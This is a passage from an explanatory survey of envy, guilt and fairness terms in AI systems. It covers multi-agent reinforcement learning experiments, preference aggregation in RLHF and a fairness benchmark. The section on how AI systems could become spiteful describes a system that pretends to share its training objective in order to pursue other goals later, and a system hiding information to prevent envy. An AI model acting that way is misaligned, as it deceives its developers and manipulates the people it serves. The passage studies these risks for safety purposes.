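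The distinction also matters for pride. Ng cites a newspaper report about a man in Tianjin who earned about 600 yuan a month and wanted a mobile phone that cost more than 9,000. He cut back on food for over four months to buy it, then cycled from friend to friend to show it off until he fainted. A system that counted the strength of his desire would have helped him buy the phone. Ng thinks the pleasure of showing off could not have been worth the hunger, so a system that counted happiness would have tried to talk him out of buying it.

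### What a filter for envy would miss

Harsanyi's broad exclusion ignores real suffering. Someone who lies awake over a sibling's success is in distress, whatever we think of the reason. Designers could count that distress as a reason to help the envious person and still forbid the system to make anyone worse off just to relieve it.

Counting only felt envy, as Ng's approach suggests, creates a different danger. If the second person in A never finds out about the first person's 30, they feel no envy, so hiding the money prevents envy as well as sharing it would. Hiding it might also be much easier for an AI system that controlled what people saw. Harsanyi's objection to happiness theories applies here. He argues that people want the real thing and not "a fool's paradise", even if they could never tell the difference.

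A complaint that looks like envy may be justified. Suppose the two people in A did the same work, and the employer paid the second one less because of her sex. She objects that her colleague gets more, and her choices may look just like those of somebody with a high alpha. A system that discarded her objection as envy would favor the employer.

This is a good argument for investigating resentment, but a poor one for giving it a numerical weight. If she was underpaid, the employer owes her the money however strongly she feels. If the system weighted resentment, a woman who had learned not to expect fair pay would get less help than one who was furious. The remedy would also be wrong, because destroying her colleague's pay would reduce her resentment without paying her anything.

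Even a designer who has decided which preferences to exclude may be unable to identify them from people's choices. Russell points out that somebody who cares a lot but is envious can look just like somebody who cares a little and isn't envious. Suppose Bob is worse off than Alice, with a caring factor of 0.54 and an envy of 0.4. He puts a weight of 1.4 on his own well-being and 0.14 on hers, a ratio of ten to one. A Bob with a caring factor of 0.1 and no envy has the same ratio, so the two make the same choices. If the machine removes the envy, it should treat the first Bob as caring more than five times as much about Alice as the second. Watching him when he is better off than Alice might help, since he then has nothing to envy, but pride could hide his caring in the same way.

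Finally, somebody has to decide which preferences to discard. Russell himself writes that AI researchers should not be in the business of deciding what people's preferences should be, which fits badly with discounting some of them. It is also hard to tell which preferences to discount. Harsanyi gives wanting a favourite sports team to win as an example of a perfectly normal desire, but it is also a desire for another team to lose. A voter who wants to limit billionaires' wealth may be envious, or may fear what billionaires do with their power. If an AI company made the decision alone, it could easily classify anger at its own profits as envy.

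An envy filter is therefore safest when it restricts the system's actions instead of trying to judge motives. A rule against making somebody worse off when nobody gains anything except relief from envy would forbid going from A to B. It would still let the system make transfers, investigate complaints and consider people's distress. Designers would have to add an exception for penalties that deter wrongdoing, but they wouldn't need to know anybody's alpha.

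### How an AI system could become spiteful itself

A system could also develop its own desire for others to lose. Russell argues that a suitably designed machine won't behave like the people it observes, even if it learns the preferences of "sadistic demons". That is plausible for a machine that studies people in order to help them, but much less plausible for one trained to imitate them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes four ways in which training could produce spite:

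- Other agents may give in to an agent that they expect to fight at any cost, so training can favour agents that really would.
- If training selects whichever agent scores highest, harming rivals can work as well as doing better oneself.
- If people retaliate when it doesn't benefit them, a system that learns from their behaviour may pick up the same tendency.
- A system that learns to punish in some situations may generalise badly and start to value punishment in others.

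The first of these works only if other agents can tell what an agent wants. In models by Eddie Dekel and colleagues, selection doesn't favour preferences about others when nobody can observe those preferences.

The fourth can happen even when training looks peaceful. Suppose each agent threatens to punish a single betrayal forever, so nobody betrays anyone. No agent has to carry out its threat, so training never penalises the threat for being too harsh. If somebody accidentally betrays one of these agents after training, it may respond with a punishment its developers have never seen.

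Spite makes conflict more likely because it makes the losses from fighting seem smaller and winning more rewarding. Suppose two AI systems want to divide 10 units. Fighting destroys 4 units and gives each an even chance of taking the remaining 6, so each expects 3. Without spite, both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 3. Now suppose each gives the other's payoff a weight of −0.5. Fighting is then worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and a share of x is worth x − 0.5 × (10 − x), which exceeds 1.5 only if x is above about 4.33. The range of shares that both would accept shrinks from 3–7 to about 4.33–5.67. At a weight of −1, it shrinks to just the equal split. Two systems that are unsure of each other's limits end up fighting more easily when this range is smaller.

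The Center on Long-Term Risk also worries that spite could stop AI systems that share human values from forming alliances to deter systems that don't. A spiteful system that had already won might also cause suffering because it valued the suffering.

The proposed remedies mostly change how developers train a system. Developers could select agents by absolute performance, reward them for benefiting others, replace some zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and filter out examples of pointless retaliation. They could also search for situations that provoke spiteful responses from the system and penalise those responses.

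These remedies would be hard to apply without making the system too reluctant to punish. An AI system may sometimes need to punish others to deter them, and a justified punishment can look the same from outside as a spiteful one. Developers therefore need tests that reveal why a system punishes. They would also have to show that the remedies don't make the system much less capable, or competitors may not adopt them.

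A less spiteful system may also get worse deals, because others fear it less. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects this effect to be small, since other systems may lack information about how spiteful their opponent is or may have already committed to a strategy. Still, the Center rates reducing spite as only moderately more likely to do good than harm.

The greatest difficulty is that the remedies matter most when developers have failed to give a system the goals they intended. In that case, the remedies might at least make its mistaken goals less spiteful. If the system's final goals grow out of motives it picks up early in training, developers must predict both those motives and what they will turn into. If its early history hardly matters, the choice of training objective may still help, but only if the system adopts something like that objective. A system that merely pretends to share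 the objective so that it can pursue other goals later would also behave well in training, so removing the reward for spite might not change its goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk isn't confident that any of these measures will work, but thinks some may take little enough effort to be worth trying.

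## Learning agents rewarded for avoiding inequality

The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that training might accidentally produce spite. Since 2018, researchers have also deliberately given learning agents envy and guilt to test whether these help them cooperate. These agents are participants, unlike the planner in *The AI Economist*, so each compares its own reward with the others'.

### Several learners in one environment

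In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment at the same time. Each changes its behaviour to earn more reward, which changes what works for the others.

The results are often poor in a social dilemma, where everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does, but each agent has a reason not to cooperate. The reason may be greed, if an agent earns more by exploiting cooperators than by joining them, or fear, if cooperating alone is worse than not cooperating. For instance, each of five boats sharing a fishery earns more by catching more today, but the stock collapses if they all do so.

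The fishery is an intertemporal dilemma because agents get the extra catch immediately, while the collapse comes later. This is especially hard for agents that learn by trial and error, because they have to connect an empty sea with something they did hundreds of steps earlier, while the other agents were also changing their behaviour.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the envy and guilt penalties from Fehr and Schmidt's formula would help learning agents cooperate.

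### Envy and guilt in the reward

The original formula compares final payoffs, but learning agents collect rewards at different moments. Hughes and colleagues therefore keep a running total for each agent:

eᵢ(now) = γλ × eᵢ(one step ago) + rᵢ(now)

Here rᵢ is the agent's ordinary reward, and γ and λ are settings between 0 and 1 that make older rewards count for less. At each step, the agent learns from its ordinary reward minus Fehr and Schmidt's two penalties, calculated from the running totals instead of final payoffs.

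Each agent can see all the agents' running totals. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with an alpha of 5 and a beta of 0.05.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with people's weights, because the agent incurs the penalty again at every step until the gap fades. *Fairness over Equality* uses the same formula, and its running totals keep 89.1 per cent of their value from one step to the next. A gap of 1 that opens once therefore produces a total penalty of β × (1 + 0.891 + 0.891² + …), or about 9.2β. With that decay, a β of 0.05 works like a β of 0.46 in the original formula, and an α of 5 works like an α of 46.

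### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues used two video games in which five agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. Each agent sees only the 15 × 15 area of squares around it.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field watered from elsewhere on the map. As waste builds up in the water, the apples grow more slowly. Each round starts with so much waste that nothing grows, so somebody has to leave the field and clean the water before anyone can eat. Those who stay in the field can eat the apples that grow as a result.

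In Harvest, new apples grow only near existing ones. An empty square has a 5 per cent chance per step of growing an apple if at least three apples are close by, 2 per cent if there are two, 0.5 per cent if there is one and no chance if there are none. A patch that the agents strip bare never recovers, but if one agent leaves the last apple, another may eat it.

Agents in both games can fine each other. The agent that imposes a fine loses 1 unit of reward and its target loses 50, which reduces the group's total by 51. Because the target loses so much more, under the original formula an agent in last place would fine another agent more than 50 ahead of it at any alpha above about 0.09.

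### What guilt and envy did

Ordinary selfish agents did badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues then tested guilty agents and envious agents separately.

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large gain when all five agents were guilty | Small gain when all five agents were guilty |
| Envy | No gain | Large gain with even one envious agent, but heavy losses to fines |

When groups of five guilty agents played Cleanup, two of the agents regularly removed large amounts of waste. An agent that has eaten more than the others can reduce its guilt fastest by cleaning, because this makes apples grow for them, so no agent has to fine another. Hughes and colleagues admit that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", since a selfish agent can stay in the field and eat apples without cleaning. Guilt therefore works only if most of the group has it.

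Guilt was less useful in Harvest. Who is ahead changes quickly with where the apples happen to be, so an agent can learn little from the penalty about whether it is overharvesting. Envious agents fined the ones that took too much, and the fined agents learned to hold back. The group ate many more apples, but the fines cancelled much of the gain. In Cleanup, a fine may drive an agent out of the field, but it doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

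How agents behave at the start also matters. In Hughes and colleagues' simplified model, a defector's guilt grows with the number of cooperators it is ahead of. A single cooperator therefore has little effect, and guilt can sustain cooperation only if several agents happen to cooperate early on. They argue that this happens in Cleanup but not in Harvest. Fining instead requires many early defectors to fine.

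### Why the timing matters

To find out how the penalties worked, Hughes and colleagues delayed them. With the delay, the guilt penalty no longer raised the group's reward in Cleanup, and the envy penalty no longer increased the number of apples eaten in Harvest.

The penalties seem to work by giving agents early feedback. Stripping a patch hurts the group much later, but it puts the greedy agent ahead immediately, so the guilt or the fine arrives while the agent can still learn which action caused it. This would explain the cooperation without assuming that the agents have come to care about fairness. If it is right, another prompt signal of overharvesting might work just as well, without giving any agent a reason to want its neighbours to have less.

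That reason had visible effects in a much simpler game, "Take apples". Two agents sit in separate rooms, and the left room starts with twice as many apples as the right one. The agent on the right has a button that removes every apple its neighbour hasn't collected yet, but it gets none of them. A selfish agent has no use for the button, but envious agents pressed it, choosing B over A from the running example.

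Guilty agents were more generous than selfish ones in two companion games. In "Give apples", the richer agent can press a button to add apples to the other room without reducing its own reward. In "Dictate apples", the button sends over the apples it has not yet eaten. Guilty agents pressed the button significantly more often in both games, even though pressing it in the second could only reduce their own reward.

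### When equal rewards are the wrong target

The agents in the 2018 games all had the same abilities and earned the same for each apple, so a large gap in rewards usually meant that an agent was free riding. *Fairness over Equality* examines what happens when agents differ.

In its simplest example, two prisoners can each cooperate or defect. The second prisoner has a previous conviction, which adds five years to any sentence.

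| First prisoner | Second prisoner | Years in prison | Gap in years | Adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 1 and 6 | 5 | 0.67 and 0.67 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 3 and 5 | 2 | 0 and 1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0 and 8 | 8 | 1 and 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 2 and 7 | 5 | 0.33 and 0.33 |

If both cooperate, the second prisoner is still five years worse off. Defecting reduces the gap to two years, so an envy penalty on the raw numbers gives him an extra reason to betray a cooperating partner. The adjusted scores rate each sentence on a scale from the worst to the best that the same prisoner could get. The two prisoners' scores are equal when both cooperate and as far apart as possible when one betrays the other.

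One of the paper's three changes to the penalties applies this adjustment to the running totals, using the lowest and highest totals each agent has reached so far. Another multiplies an agent's envy and guilt weights by a number that depends on its type, so that agents with more influence on the environment can face a stricter standard.

With the third change, an agent no longer needs to see every other agent's total. It reads the totals of the agents within its view. For the rest, it uses the most recent estimate held by an agent it can see, so information spreads through the group from one agent to another.

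The experiments used two games. Coins has two players, each with its own colour of coin. In the standard version, picking up any coin gives a player a reward of 1, but taking a coin of the other player's colour reduces that player's reward by 2. Harvest had ten agents this time, and instead of fining one another, they could "zap" another agent to remove it from the game for 25 steps. In the unequal versions, some agents earned 1.5 for each item and others 0.5.

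In the game Coins, agents without any penalty took every coin and averaged a reward of about zero. The original envy and guilt penalties improved the result somewhat, but the agent that earned more per coin still often took the other's coins. With the three changes, both agents learned to collect only their own.

In Harvest, the original penalty made the agents that earned 0.5 per apple stop moving altogether, because they could never catch up and were penalized heavily for being behind. This left the apples to the agents that earned more. With the changes, both types kept harvesting, zapped each other less and left more apples to regrow.

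The changes also helped when agents had different abilities. In one version of Harvest, half of the agents could zap over a wider area. The original penalty increased the group's overall reward but widened the gap between the two types of agent, while the revised penalty nearly eliminated that gap.

The revised penalties produced good results, with ten training runs for each condition, but it isn't clear which change was responsible. *Fairness over Equality* tests the original penalties against versions with all three changes. It also uses multipliers chosen by hand for each game, and its appendix lists values from 1 to 13.5.

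A more basic problem is that the adjustment measures an agent against the best total it has reached, which may be far below what it could have reached. If stronger neighbours have always kept an agent from getting more than 2, the agent counts as doing perfectly well at 2. Ignoring the fixed difference seems reasonable for prisoners with different records, but the adjustment ignores it whatever the reason for the difference. If 30 and 12 in distribution A are the most that each person has ever had, the adjusted penalty for A is zero.

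### Aiming for a ratio

Instead of penalising gaps, designers can give an agent a target for how its own reward should compare with everybody else's. Psychologists call a person's preference about such divisions their social value orientation. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, brought it into reinforcement learning by turning the ratio of rewards into an angle:

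angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

utility = own reward − w × |target angle − actual angle|

A target of 0° means the agent gets everything, 90° means the others get everything, and 45° means an equal split. For the first person in the running example, the angle is about 22° in A, 45° in B and 43.5° in C. Like the Gini coefficient, the angle depends only on proportions, so B meets a 45° target exactly even though it wastes the most.

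McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents that played Cleanup and a version of Harvest in groups of five. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The equality score below runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all get the same amount.

| Targets in the population | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
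|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Groups of agents trained to prefer an equal split had the most equal rewards in Harvest, but they earned less than half as much as groups of altruists, which were trained to prefer that others get the reward, and almost nothing in Cleanup. The altruists earned a lot but divided it very unevenly, because most of them did the work while a few specialised in receiving the apples, against their own preferences.

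McKee and colleagues conclude that a mixture of targets works best. The median agent earned more in mixed populations than in uniform ones, with 27.8 versus 15.8 in Harvest and 14.4 versus 4.2 in Cleanup. But the most successful mixture had an average target of 75°, and no uniform population was tested at that target. At 45°, the only average that both kinds of population shared, mixing raised the total in Harvest from 666 to 764 and left the total in Cleanup near zero. Much of that mixture's success may therefore come from its high average target.

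The equal-split agents were also at a disadvantage because McKee and colleagues tested values of the weight w, chose the one that worked best for altruists, and used it for all the agents.

*Fairness over Equality* also includes this design, with a target of 45° and weights chosen for it. In the unequal version of Harvest, the agents earned more than they did under envy and guilt, but the poorer ones singled out the richer ones to zap. Removing a richer agent brought the ratio closer to the target. Both types zapped equally often, but the richer agents spent more time out of the game. The three changes eliminated this difference. Even in the ordinary version of Coins, where the two agents are alike, the target ratio did worse than envy and guilt.

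Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use the angle differently:

utility = own reward × cos(angle) + average reward of the others × sin(angle)

This is no longer an inequality penalty, although the name is the same. At 45° it weights the agent's own reward and the others' average equally, so in the running example it ranks A first, C second and B last. Somebody else's gain counts as a loss only if the angle is negative, which makes the agent spiteful.

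Madhushani and colleagues mainly wanted to produce varied training partners. They trained agents with different angles, then trained a selfish agent to do as well as possible with these partners and tested it with new ones. In games where the best move depends on what the partner does, the selfish agent learned to adapt to each training partner, which could also help with new partners. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it settled on one fixed behaviour and did poorly with new partners.

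### Adjusting for each agent's impact

Two agents with the same reward may have contributed very different amounts to it. *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi, 2023) therefore multiplies each neighbour's running total of reward by an estimate of that neighbour's impact, from 0 to 1, before comparing it with the agent's own total.

To estimate a neighbour's impact, each agent trains a neural network to predict its own next situation from everybody's actions. It then removes that neighbour from the network's input and measures how much the prediction changes. Removing a neighbour who cleans the river changes the prediction much more than removing one who just walks around.

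The adjustment has an odd consequence. Suppose an agent has 10, a hard-working cleaner has 2 and an impact of 1, and an idle neighbour has 10 and an impact of 0.2. The cleaner and the neighbour both have adjusted totals of 2, so the agent's guilt term is the same for both, even though the neighbour has as much as the agent and the cleaner has far less. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi intend this, since in their view agents should take more responsibility for those who contribute little.

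They compared four methods. "Social influence" rewards agents for actions that change what others do. For the envy and guilt formula, they used only the guilt term, with a beta of 0.05.

| Reward | Cleanup: total reward | Harvest: total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 484.4 | 622.2 |
| Guilt | 431.7 | 494.7 |
| Social influence | 554.2 | 475.5 |
| Guilt adjusted for impact | 663.2 | 685.5 |

The second row is more surprising than the last, because ordinary guilt did worse than plain selfishness in both games, though it had worked very well in Cleanup in the 2018 experiments. One likely reason is that the Cleanup agents used a newer learning algorithm, with which even selfish agents earned a fair amount. All four methods performed about equally in Harvest with that algorithm, so the Harvest column comes from the older one. Another likely reason is that Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi didn't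 search for the best settings. *Fairness over Equality* did search, and its envy and guilt penalties beat selfish learning in the ordinary version of Harvest. The benefit of guilt evidently depends on details such as the learning algorithm and the choice of settings, which have little to do with fairness.

The adjusted agents' advantage could also come partly from a stronger penalty. Multiplying a neighbour's positive total by a number below 1 can only increase the agent's guilt, so the adjusted agents were penalised more than the ordinary ones at the same beta. The method also requires access to every agent's actions, and the training runs took 10 to 28 days each.

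### When inequity aversion spreads

In all these experiments, researchers decided which agents would dislike inequality. In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell (2026) asks whether the trait could spread by itself in a population that also contains selfish agents.

In his model, two players divide 10 units by each demanding 2.5, 5 or 7.5. If the demands total 10 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Selfish players care only about their own share, while fair-minded players subtract from theirs a quarter of the gap between the two shares, whoever is ahead, so their alpha and beta are both 0.25.

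Each pair plays 50 rounds. The players start with random beliefs, keep count of what their partner has demanded and choose whatever seems best against that record. They don't know which type their partner is. The table gives the average number of units a player collects over the 50 rounds.

| Player | With a selfish partner | With a fair-minded partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 228 | 223 |
| Fair-minded | 236 | 234 |

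Fair-minded players collect more than selfish ones with either kind of partner, even though they care about something besides their own share. Two fair-minded players settle into a stable pattern after about 2.8 rounds on average, and in 95 per cent of cases that pattern is the equal split. Two selfish players take about 6.1 rounds and reach the equal split 82 per cent of the time. Until they agree, they often waste some or all of the 10 units.

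Mixed pairs also usually end up sharing equally. The fair-minded player gets the larger share in 7.2 per cent of cases and the selfish player in 2.1 per cent, because fair-minded players are slower to give in. Suppose a player expects its partner to demand either 5 or 7.5. A selfish player demands 2.5 once it thinks 7.5 is more likely than not. A fair-minded player, for whom the small share is worth only 2.5 − 1.25 = 1.25, has to be about 71 per cent sure that its partner will demand 7.5.

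In the model, types that collect more leave more offspring, so the fair-minded type eventually takes over an infinitely large population from any starting share above zero. With 200 players, it took over in 990 of 1,000 simulations. It was less reliable when it started out rare, but it still took over in 77 of the 87 runs that began with 20 or fewer fair-minded players.

This result depends on the learning. In an earlier bargaining model, Jeong-Yoo Kim and Kyu-Min Lee found that inequity aversion spreads when players know each other's type, but not reliably when they are uncertain. In Torsell's model, a player can't see its partner's preferences, but it learns over many rounds what the partner demands.

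The size of the advantage depends on what the players can demand. If the unequal demands are 1 and 9, two fair-minded players collect 205 each and two selfish ones 179 each. If the demands are 4 and 6, the advantage almost disappears, with fair-minded players collecting 223 each and selfish ones 222.

Torsell doesn't claim that the model predicts how common inequity aversion is among people. The model includes only two types of player, and a third might do better than both. It also covers only one game, in which inequity aversion helps players agree before they waste much. In other games, it may put them at a disadvantage. For example, a responder who rejects a low offer in a single anonymous ultimatum game ends up with less than if they had accepted.

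## Fairness terms and fair division in language models

The agents in Cleanup and Harvest get their rewards from a game, whereas a language model gets much of its reward from people's judgements. People disagree about which answers are good, so the model's developers have to combine conflicting preferences even if they never write a fairness term.

### One reward model for everybody

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, a program that predicts these choices by giving each answer a score. They train the language model to maximize this score minus a penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model.

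Developers usually pool everyone's choices and fit one reward model to them. The fitted model gives some preferences more influence than others, so pooling is already a rule for weighing people's preferences, although Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) say in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that it largely sidesteps the question of how to combine them.

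An example from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows the rule's effect. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer a new answer to the old one by 1 unit of utility, and 30 per cent prefer the old one by 10 units. Under the usual model of choice, a rater who prefers an answer by x units picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The first group then picks the new answer 73 per cent of the time, and the second almost never does. Raters as a whole pick it 0.7 × 73 = 51 per cent of the time, so the reward model scores it higher, even though switching to it changes average utility by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 units.

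Aouad and colleagues prove that, for one kind of data, pooling works like averaging people's preferences with unequal weights. A person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the questions, where p is the probability that they pick the first answer. This value is 0.25 on a question where the person is torn and about 0.01 where they are 99 per cent sure. In the example, the second group still counts as a block of ordinary votes, and the old answer would win if the group made up 40 per cent of raters. Pooling ignores only how much more this group cares than the others, so Aouad and colleagues go too far when they conclude that, in the limit, the people who care most are ignored.

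The sign estimator, a proposed remedy, changes how developers fit the scores. In a simulation with digital stand-ins for real users, it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. But it assumes that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. It would not help in the example, because it also favours whichever answer raters pick more than half the time. No method can recover average utility from such choices in every case.

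### How training amplifies the majority

The next stage of training exaggerates the majority's preference further. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove this in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* for the best model that standard RLHF or DPO can reach.

Suppose a share p of raters prefers one answer to another, and the model started out equally likely to give either. The fitted scores differ by ln(p/(1 − p)). If d is the weight of the drift penalty, the model that maximises the objective has odds of

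e^(score difference / d) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/d)

for the preferred answer. Developers usually set d between 0.01 and 0.1, so they raise the population's odds to a power between 10 and 100.

| Raters who prefer the answer | How often the model gives it, d = 1 | How often the model gives it, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% |

A larger d would bring back the minority's answer, but it would also tie the model more closely to its behaviour before training. Slocum and colleagues therefore split the drift penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model near its starting point and one that rewards variety. Developers can then increase the reward for variety alone. At one setting, the model gives each answer as often as people prefer it, apart from the influence of the starting model.

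The best results came from settings between that one and the standard one, because too much variety lowers quality. Some disagreement is also noise. Raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time in the data used, and researchers think much of this was random error. A model is not being fair to anyone if it gives the wrong answer to a sum a fifth of the time because a fifth of people do.

### Training for the worst-served group

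Varying the answers does not ensure that any group is well served on average. In 2024 Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which applies maximin to groups of raters:

1. Divide the raters into groups with similar preferences.
2. Fit a separate reward model to each group's choices.
3. Train the language model to maximise the lowest of the groups' average rewards, each minus the drift penalty.

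Written out, the objective is

maximise over models: minimum over groups g of [average reward for g − d × drift]

The second step is difficult for small groups, because each reward model learns only from its own group's choices. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated one of the original experiments, in which a majority of raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted concise ones. The method seems designed mainly to protect small minorities, but the minority's results got worse as its share of the raters shrank, and they came close to parity only when that share reached about 20 per cent.

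People in different groups often like some of the same things, such as correct or polite answers. In SharedRep-RLHF, by Mukherjee and colleagues, the reward models learn a set of shared traits from everyone's choices and use each group's own choices only to estimate how much that group values each trait. This leaves much less to estimate from a small group's choices. If the groups have nothing in common, the method reduces to MaxMin-RLHF.

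The method was tested on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and single-turn dialogue. It gave the minority better results than MaxMin-RLHF, with gains of up to 20 per cent in how often the method's answers won a comparison, and it helped most when the minority was small. It better estimates what the minority wants, while keeping the same maximin objective.

### Utilitarian, Nash and maximin training

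Suppose a model can give short or long answers. Seventy per cent of users get 1 unit of benefit from a short answer and nothing from a long one, and the rest have the opposite preference. If a share q of answers is short, the majority gets q on average and the minority gets 1 − q.

Suppose 70% of users prefer short answers, 30% prefer long ones, and each user's payoff is the share of answers that match their preference. If q is the share of short answers, a utilitarian objective maximises 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), so every answer should be short. A Nash objective maximises the product of all users' payoffs, which is equivalent to maximising 0.7 × ln(q) + 0.3 × ln(1 − q). The maximum occurs where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), so q is 0.7. A maximin objective maximises the lowest payoff, which requires q = 1 − q, so q is 0.5.

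| Objective | Short answers | Majority's average | Minority's average | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Nash | 70% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| Maximin | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

If raters always choose the style they like, standard RLHF with d = 0.1 gives short answers 99.98 per cent of the time, nearly the same as the utilitarian objective. Nash gives each style in proportion to the number of people who want it. Maximin ignores group size and would give long answers half the time even if only one user in a thousand wanted them.

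A model that could identify each user's group could answer everyone in the style they prefer. The choice of objective matters when the model can't identify the group, or when one decision affects both groups.

### Identifying groups and comparing their rewards

Mukherjee and colleagues assume that developers know which group each rater belongs to, although a procedure from MaxMin-RLHF could also sort raters into groups by their choices. Either way, maximin protects only the average member of a group, so it doesn't help someone with unusual tastes in a well-served group. Smaller groups would protect more people but leave fewer ratings for each group.

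Comparing rewards between groups is a deeper problem. Suppose we multiply or divide all of the minority's rewards in the example by 3.

| Objective | Short answers, original rewards | Minority's rewards × 3 | Minority's rewards ÷ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Nash | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Maximin | 50% | 75% | 25% |

The utilitarian objective favours people with large rewards, and maximin favours people with small ones. Only the Nash objective is unaffected by the scale of each person's rewards, but Nash and maximin both depend on where each person's zero is. If we add 1 to all of the minority's rewards, Nash and maximin both give 100 per cent short answers.

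Pairwise choices can't show which group is worst served, because they depend only on differences between rewards. Adding 1 to all of a group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices. The scale of the rewards is inferred from how consistently people choose. Somebody who always picks the short answer may just be paying closer attention than somebody who picks it 70 per cent of the time, but will seem to have much more at stake. Developers who train for the worst-served group therefore need other evidence of which group that is.

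A small group with extreme ratings can also dominate a maximin objective. Suppose 1 per cent of users get only 0.1 from long answers, everybody else gets 1 from short answers, and neither group gets anything from the other style. If q is the share of short answers, maximin requires q = 0.1 × (1 − q), so 99 per cent of users get the style they want in only about 9 per cent of answers. If the developers rely on self-reported ratings, a group can gain by claiming to be dissatisfied with everything. The rewards may also reflect envy of other groups, unless the developers exclude it.

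Wojtowicz and colleagues describe rules under which nobody gains by misreporting, assuming that people's utilities depend linearly on a known set of features. One rule holds a separate vote on each decision and counts only which option people prefer, so exaggerating has no effect. Another picks a person at random and follows their reported preferences. A report matters only if the person who made it is picked, and that person does best if the report is true. In the example, this second rule gives short answers 70 per cent of the time, as the Nash objective does, but without comparing anybody's rewards.

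They also show how to maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. If the minority in the example must get at least 0.2 on average, 80 per cent of the answers are short. Raising that minimum as far as possible gives maximin. A designer can choose a point between maximising total welfare and maximin, but setting the minimum again requires measuring how well off each group is.

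### Choosing whose feedback to collect

Developers often can't afford enough human ratings, so they have an AI system predict what people would prefer. These predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) uses a social welfare function to decide which people to ask for ratings.

They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 that measures how accurately the training data represent their preferences. It is 1 minus the average squared error of the predictions, and a question that the person has answered counts as having no error. The objective is then a weighted sum of

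(utility + 0.5)^ρ / ρ

over all the people. This is Atkinson's formula with ρ equal to 1 − ε, apart from the added 0.5, so a lower ρ gives more priority to people whose preferences are poorly represented.

At each step, the method selects the question that should raise this sum most. With a ρ of −5, reducing an error by a given amount counts about 4.2 times as much for someone with a utility of 0.6 as for someone with a utility of 0.9. Designers can also give more weight to a chosen group, such as students who want guidance instead of quick answers from an educational assistant.

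Ding and colleagues collected "human" answers to 20 per cent of the questions and used AI predictions for the rest. When they gave extra weight to a target group and to poorly represented people, a model trained on this mixture closed 75 to 86 per cent of the average gap between training only on predictions and training only on true answers. It also predicted new people's preferences better than models whose questions were chosen at random.

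Accuracy is easier to compare between people than reward is, which avoids much of the trouble with maximin training. But under this objective, a person counts as perfectly well off if the data describe their preferences correctly, even if the finished model acts against those preferences. The training experiments also used synthetic preferences of invented personas, whereas real people may answer carelessly or change their minds. The target group was a random tenth of the personas.

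### The Social Welfare Function benchmark

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests how language models behave when they decide who gets what. In it, 20 models assigned tasks to 12 smaller language models of very different ability, and each task counted as a job opportunity for the model that received it. The tasks were mathematics problems and questions that required combining several facts.

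Shi and colleagues grouped tasks into 63 sequences of 50, so that the same recipients did best throughout each sequence. An allocator could therefore get better results by giving most of the work to a few recipients, which left little for the others. The allocator started with a rating of each recipient's general ability. After each attempt, it was shown the return so far (successes divided by costs, where longer answers cost more) and the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient had received. If a recipient failed, the allocator could give the task to another.

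The score was (1 − G) × return, which resembles the "equality times productivity" of *The AI Economist*. The table shows some of the models and three simple rules.

| Allocator | Equality (1 − G) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (1st) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Kimi K2 (3rd) | 0.637 | 47.61 | 28.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (5th) | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 |
| Grok 4 (16th) | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
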